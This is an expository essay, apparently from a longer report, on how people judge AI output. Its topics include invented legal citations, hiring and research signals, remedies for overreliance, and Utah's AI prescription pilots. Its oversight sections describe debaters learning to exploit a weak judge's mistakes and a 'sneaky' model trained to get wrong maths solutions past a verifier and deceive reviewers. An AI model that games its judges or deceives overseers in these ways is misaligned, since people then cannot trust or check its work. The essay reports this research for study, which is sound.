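By then Schwartz had strong evidence that the decisions did not exist, since neither the opposing lawyers nor the judge could find them. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023, and made clear that they would have been in much less trouble if they had admitted the problem when others first raised it. He also examined the longest of the invented decisions and called its legal analysis "gibberish", which a lawyer might have noticed by reading it carefully, even without searching a database.

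These errors came to light faster than Deloitte's. Avianca's lawyers had the skill to check the citations and stood to gain if they were false, whereas Deloitte's client had commissioned the report and had no such reason to look for invented sources.

### Counting false citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December. The database therefore grew by about 87 cases a month in the second half of 2025 and about 152 a month after that.

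Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. An accusation by the other side isn't enough, though Charlotin makes a few exceptions. The database also leaves out fake citations that didn't come from AI.

This count can't show how often lawyers file invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed and those that an opponent noticed but the court never ruled on. Better checking also raises the count. If courts caught 100 of 1,000 bad filings in one year and 200 of 500 in the next, the database would grow twice as fast while the number of bad filings halved.

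eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because people should then have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024 as well. That isn't a strong argument. Courts don't usually go back through old filings to check the citations, so errors they missed at the time mostly stay missed.

The count is still useful as a rough minimum. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the publicity around the first such incident would keep lawyers from making the same mistake, but lawyers have continued to make it.

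Researchers have to test the tools to estimate error rates. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found that specialised legal research systems, which retrieve documents before answering, hallucinate in 17% to 33% of their answers. These figures don't measure how often bad answers end up in court filings, because a lawyer who checks every citation may get many bad answers without filing any.

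### Cover letters and hiring

Databases that record both good and bad work avoid some of these problems. One such database comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers bid with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert used its records to test whether these proposals had lost their value as a signal of ability. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications.

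An AI model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored each proposal from 0 to 18 on how well it fitted the job. Five criteria concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post. Four were more general, such as clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring criteria counted double, and a worker who had copied an earlier proposal almost word for word got no credit for tailoring.

The table compares jobs before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with later ones. Except in the last row, the later figures cover only jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

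| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped a worker as much as a typical (one standard deviation) rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None detectable |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Applicants spent only about a minute and a half on average reading the post and writing the proposal, but that was enough to make the proposal informative.

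In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals with AI. Proposals from the tool averaged 11.9 points, and those that workers spent more time on tended to score lower. Effort still predicted a good result after ChatGPT's release, but employers couldn't see it directly and could no longer judge it from the proposal.

Polished writing never seems to have mattered much to these employers. Galdin and Silbert found that even before ChatGPT, employers showed no detectable willingness to pay for the general criteria, which included good English and a professional tone. Employers paid for evidence that the worker had thought about the particular job, and AI made that easy to produce too.

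Employers only partly adjusted. In 2024, a well-tailored proposal was still worth $15 to a worker, although it no longer predicted a good result. Some employers may have kept judging workers by how well they tailored their proposals after this had stopped working.

Galdin and Silbert could identify AI use only when workers used the site's own tool, which wrote 14% of the later proposals. They therefore counted text pasted from ChatGPT as human writing, which makes comparisons between AI and human proposals within the later period unreliable. Comparing proposals over time avoids this problem, but the market was also changing in other ways. Applications per job more than doubled, and more of them came from workers who had not yet been hired on the site. Still, scores for the same workers rose sharply when the tool arrived, which suggests that AI contributed.

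In their best-known result, they used a model fitted to the earlier data to simulate hiring if proposals revealed nothing about ability. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages would fall by 5%, while employers as a group would benefit slightly, because the lower prices would make up for the weaker workers. Nobody has observed these changes, and the simulation leaves out any new signals that might replace proposals, although employers on the same platform seem to have turned to work histories.

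### Research papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar change in science. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in the journal Science, covers 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024.

To detect AI use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. They then flagged later abstracts whose vocabulary resembled the rewritten ones. This method misses authors who edit the AI's text heavily, and it can't show whether AI helped with anything beyond the abstract.

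After their first flagged paper, authors posted more papers than similar authors without one. The estimated increase was 53% in the biology repository, 60% in the social sciences repository and 36% in the repository for mathematics, physics and computing. Authors who happen to be writing a lot have more chances to be flagged, which may exaggerate these figures.

Kusumegi and colleagues then tested whether complex writing was still a sign of good research. They measured complexity by the length of words and sentences, and counted a paper from 2023 or later as good if a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference.

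The researchers conclude that complex AI language often disguises weak research. Their evidence of weakness is that reviewers rejected these papers or gave them low scores, so if the research was weak, the language didn't hide it very well. Reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like AI, as the trained writers seem to have done with fiction, in which case the research may have been no worse than in other papers.

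Carelessness could also explain the pattern. An abstract full of the model's long words may be unedited, and authors who don't edit may also do weaker research. The study can't separate these explanations because authors chose whether to use AI. It also measures complexity, which isn't the same as fluency and can make a paper harder to read.

An editor who doesn't know which papers used AI sees both kinds together, so the two relationships partly cancel out and the editor can infer less about any particular paper from complex prose. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) calls thin research in confident prose "polished mediocrity". Such papers force reviewers to look harder at the substance when they also have more papers to review.

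Judging papers by the quality of their prose favoured people who write easily in English. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43% to 89% after adopting AI, depending on the repository, compared with 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Some of the additional papers may be good research that language barriers had held back. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer learn much from the prose will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would undo some of this benefit.

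Both sets of records end in mid-2024, and models have improved greatly since then. If models now improve the work itself as well as the writing, a polished paper or proposal may more often be as good as it looks.

### Cases, records and experiments

Most experiments show one person one answer. The cases show what happens when several people handle the same work and each has some reason to think it is sound. LoDuca trusted a colleague, and Deloitte's client received a report that the firm had supposedly reviewed. The cases also show people defending an error after others have questioned it, which the puzzle experiments could not test. Large records add evidence of how readers adapt over months or years, as the employers on Freelancer.com did.

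Cases become known because somebody caught the error, so they provide no evidence about the false citations nobody noticed and very little about the accurate AI work that readers were right to accept. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice about ibuprofen is unlikely to appear in any database of AI errors. Experimenters can count such mistakes, and can assign AI use at random instead of inferring it from a writer's vocabulary.

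Some of these strengths can be combined, as the researchers at Reading did when they submitted GPT-4's exam scripts to markers who didn't know about the test. A consulting firm could likewise add invented references to some of its own drafts, count how many its reviewers catch, and remove the rest before the client sees the drafts.

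## Tests of ways to help people judge better

A firm can plant false references in its own drafts to measure how many its reviewers miss, but it still needs a way to help them catch more. A remedy works if people reject more of the wrong output without rejecting more of the correct output. Combining pay with feedback met this standard in the puzzle experiments. AI labels mostly haven't met it, because they make readers more cautious about everything the AI wrote.

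A general warning, such as a line under every answer saying that chatbots make mistakes, probably has the same weakness. A hypothetical reader who gets 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones would see the same line under all 100 and couldn't tell which were wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
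| General warning | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 62 |
| Help in spotting errors | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |

Suppose a person sees 100 AI answers, 80 of them right, and a warning cuts the share he accepts from 90% to 70%, for right and wrong answers alike. The warning would look like a success in an experiment that showed people only wrong answers. But he rejects 16 more right answers to avoid accepting 4 wrong ones, so he gains only if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one. That may well be true of some medical advice.

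### Wording that expresses doubt

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, four of which were right and four wrong. Half the answers opened with an expression of doubt, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for another ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

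People who saw answers with doubt expressed in the first person got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw the same answers without any doubt. Impersonal doubt raised accuracy by only 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. An exploratory analysis splits the results by whether the AI was right.

| Questions people got right | AI right, no doubt | AI right, doubt | AI wrong, no doubt | AI wrong, doubt |
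|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people did 3 points worse if it was right and 8 points better if it was wrong, which roughly meets the standard. When it expressed doubt impersonally, they did 12 points worse and 15 points better, which is closer to the effect of the general warning. All these estimates are imprecise.

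The researchers added the doubt at random, so it carried no information about which answers were wrong. The doubt probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others. A model that expressed doubt only when it was wrong should help more, but at the rates in the table's first row, accuracy would be only about 3 points higher than with random doubt. People who learned the doubt was reliable would presumably respond to it more strongly. On a yes-or-no question, they could get everything right by reversing each doubtful answer.

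People without the AI were the most accurate, answering 74.2% of questions correctly, and nearly all of them searched the web. They got 77.9% right on the questions the AI answered correctly and 64.7% on the ones it got wrong. People who saw the AI's answers with no expression of doubt got 88.5% and 33.0% right on the same two sets. At these rates, access to an AI raises accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. That threshold was only 36% in the first puzzle experiment, where people did much worse on their own.

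Having the system express doubt in the first person also made people less keen to use it (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25), which gives developers a commercial reason to leave such wording out.

Whether people rely on an answer depends heavily on exactly how it expresses confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time and "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. These percentages are all multiples of 4, so each probably comes from only about 25 responses. Still, a phrase that stops nearly everyone from relying on an answer will do a lot of harm when the answer is right.

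Showing uncertainty with numbers or colours has helped people less than expressing it in words. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, and some saw uncertain words highlighted in red. None of these groups was more accurate than people who saw no scores.

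Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 83% to 89% when it was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. The general warning had the opposite effect. Scores for each step made people check less, opening links on 32% of questions instead of 56%. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised the key information. A small model produced the scores, and Villavicencio and colleagues chose not to screen out bad ones because models are often overconfident about wrong answers. The experiment is therefore a fair test of that model's scores, but it doesn't show what accurate scores could do.

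### Links and explanations

Links let readers check an answer, but a link can also persuade people who never open it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants opened links on about a third of the questions, but on about two-thirds they said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources. One wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "I assumed it was the right answer". That is a sensible shortcut if the title is accurate and the source is good.

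Explanations have a poor record of helping people judge AI answers. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), they can make people accept more wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. An explanation that shows each line of a calculation may meet that condition. The explanation that warfarin acts on clotting and ibuprofen on inflammation does not, because someone with no medical training would have to learn some pharmacology to see why this doesn't make the two drugs safe to take together.

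*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) recommends providing accurate, relevant sources and pointing out inconsistencies within an answer, but advises developers to test both on users first. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites evidence that readers respond more to whether a model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. Pointing out inconsistencies will therefore help when an error makes an answer contradict itself, but it would not have exposed the reassurance about ibuprofen, which was consistent.

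### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies for overreliance into those that show how certain the AI is and those that get people to consider the evidence themselves. Having people answer before they see the AI's answer is a remedy of the second kind. Such methods, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, come from medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and pause to consider another diagnosis.

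In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people test three cognitive forcing designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. One made participants commit to a decision before they saw the recommendation. The designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than showing an explanation did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. Participants who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much disruption can make people do the task worse.

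Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. If that pattern is general, the people who most need help judging AI recommendations benefit least from forcing.

Answering first also requires some knowledge of the subject. A pharmacist who writes down her own view will notice when the chatbot contradicts it. The man with back pain would be guessing, and might then drop his guess at once or cling to it against good advice.

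### Debate between AI systems

A reader who can't find an error may still recognise one when somebody points it out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a less capable judge decides between them. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. The man on warfarin already has two chatbots that disagree. If they debated, the one that gave the warning could reply that taking ibuprofen with food doesn't remove the risk of bleeding.

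*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested whether debates between AI models help judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. People who judged the debates got 88% right, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the possible answers. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

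The researchers also tested a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, but debate worked better. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when the single adviser was. The models were already good at arguing for right answers, so they had more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. Training a model to win raters' approval carries much the same risk of making it more convincing when it is wrong.

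Debate may have worked so well because the judges could rely on the marked quotations. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without marked quotations in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific topics, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), in three turns of up to 100 words each. People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead, accuracy stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

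This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. By design, about half the judges held a false belief about the topic, and the group's starting accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had only confused the judges into guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and with so few, 57.6% isn't reliably better than guessing or than the 48.8% after a single adviser.

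Some judges were much more reliable than others. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgments were that confident, so relying on them alone would leave most questions undecided. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

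Weaker AI judges gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge got better at mathematics but learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Critics and solutions that are easier to check

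In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic, a model that looks for errors in a piece of work, to review computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist, and a reader who believed those reports would reject good code. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

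Critics may also help train better models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak judge grades a stronger model's answer after reading a critic's argument about it. The paper also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model became stronger.

Developers can instead train a model to write work that is easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model had two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in the sneaky role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and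 repeated the process.

Over the rounds, people with little time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder for people to check. A developer can therefore train a model to write solutions that people can check, but the same procedure also produces a model that is good at deceiving them, which the developer has to keep out of use. The method also needs problems with known answers.

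### Oral examinations

Institutions can also test the person who handed in the work. An examiner might ask a pharmacy student why ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, then change the drug or the patient's age and ask again. A student who let a chatbot do the work will probably struggle. The same approach works in offices. Asking LoDuca a few questions about the invented decisions in *Mata v. Avianca* would have revealed that he had signed the filing without reading them.

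Oral examinations take a lot of time, since 300 students at 20 minutes each take 100 hours. A fluent speaker who doesn't know the subject may also impress an examiner, as Dr Fox impressed his audience, while a nervous student who does know it may do badly. Asking everyone similar questions and marking content separately from delivery should reduce both errors. Somebody still has to check whether the essay is right, because the examination only tests whether the student understands the subject.

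### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

If the AI makes a serious error for a share *r* of patients, the chance of at least one such error among *n* patients is *1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*.

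| Share of patients with a serious error | At least one in the first 100 | At least one in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

The first stage would almost certainly expose a bad system but probably miss a rare error. Even if the physician finds nothing wrong in 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. The table's figures also hold only if she catches every error. If she catches 60%, her chance of noticing a 1-in-100 error during the first stage falls from 63% to 45%. She may well catch fewer as she gets used to approving sensible prescriptions. Choosing a treatment for some patients before she sees the AI's choice might help.

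Some of Utah's other pilots set a pass mark. An AI from the company Legion must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 prescription requests before they stop reviewing each request in advance, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. That allows at most four disagreements. An AI whose decisions physicians would reject 3% of the time in the long run would have about a 13% chance of passing, and one they would reject 1% of the time would have about an 11% chance of failing.

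High agreement between reviewers and an AI can also mean that the reviewers approve whatever they see. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process* asks companies to compare how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how often they disagree with one another. If two physicians working separately disagree on 10% of cases, a regulator should be suspicious of 99% agreement with the AI.

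An earlier pilot suggests that Utah is willing to go slowly. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes an AI from Doctronic that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients. After about three months, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses that reviews of ordinary patients might never have revealed.

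Nolla also has a financial reason to avoid errors. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's twelve-month *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical harm its AI causes.

Acne is a sensible place to start, since most mistakes will do little harm. But a physician who reviews only the AI's record of a case can't notice a fact the AI never asked about. If a patient hasn't mentioned that she is pregnant, the AI may choose a treatment that doctors avoid in pregnancy, and the prescription will look fine to the reviewer.
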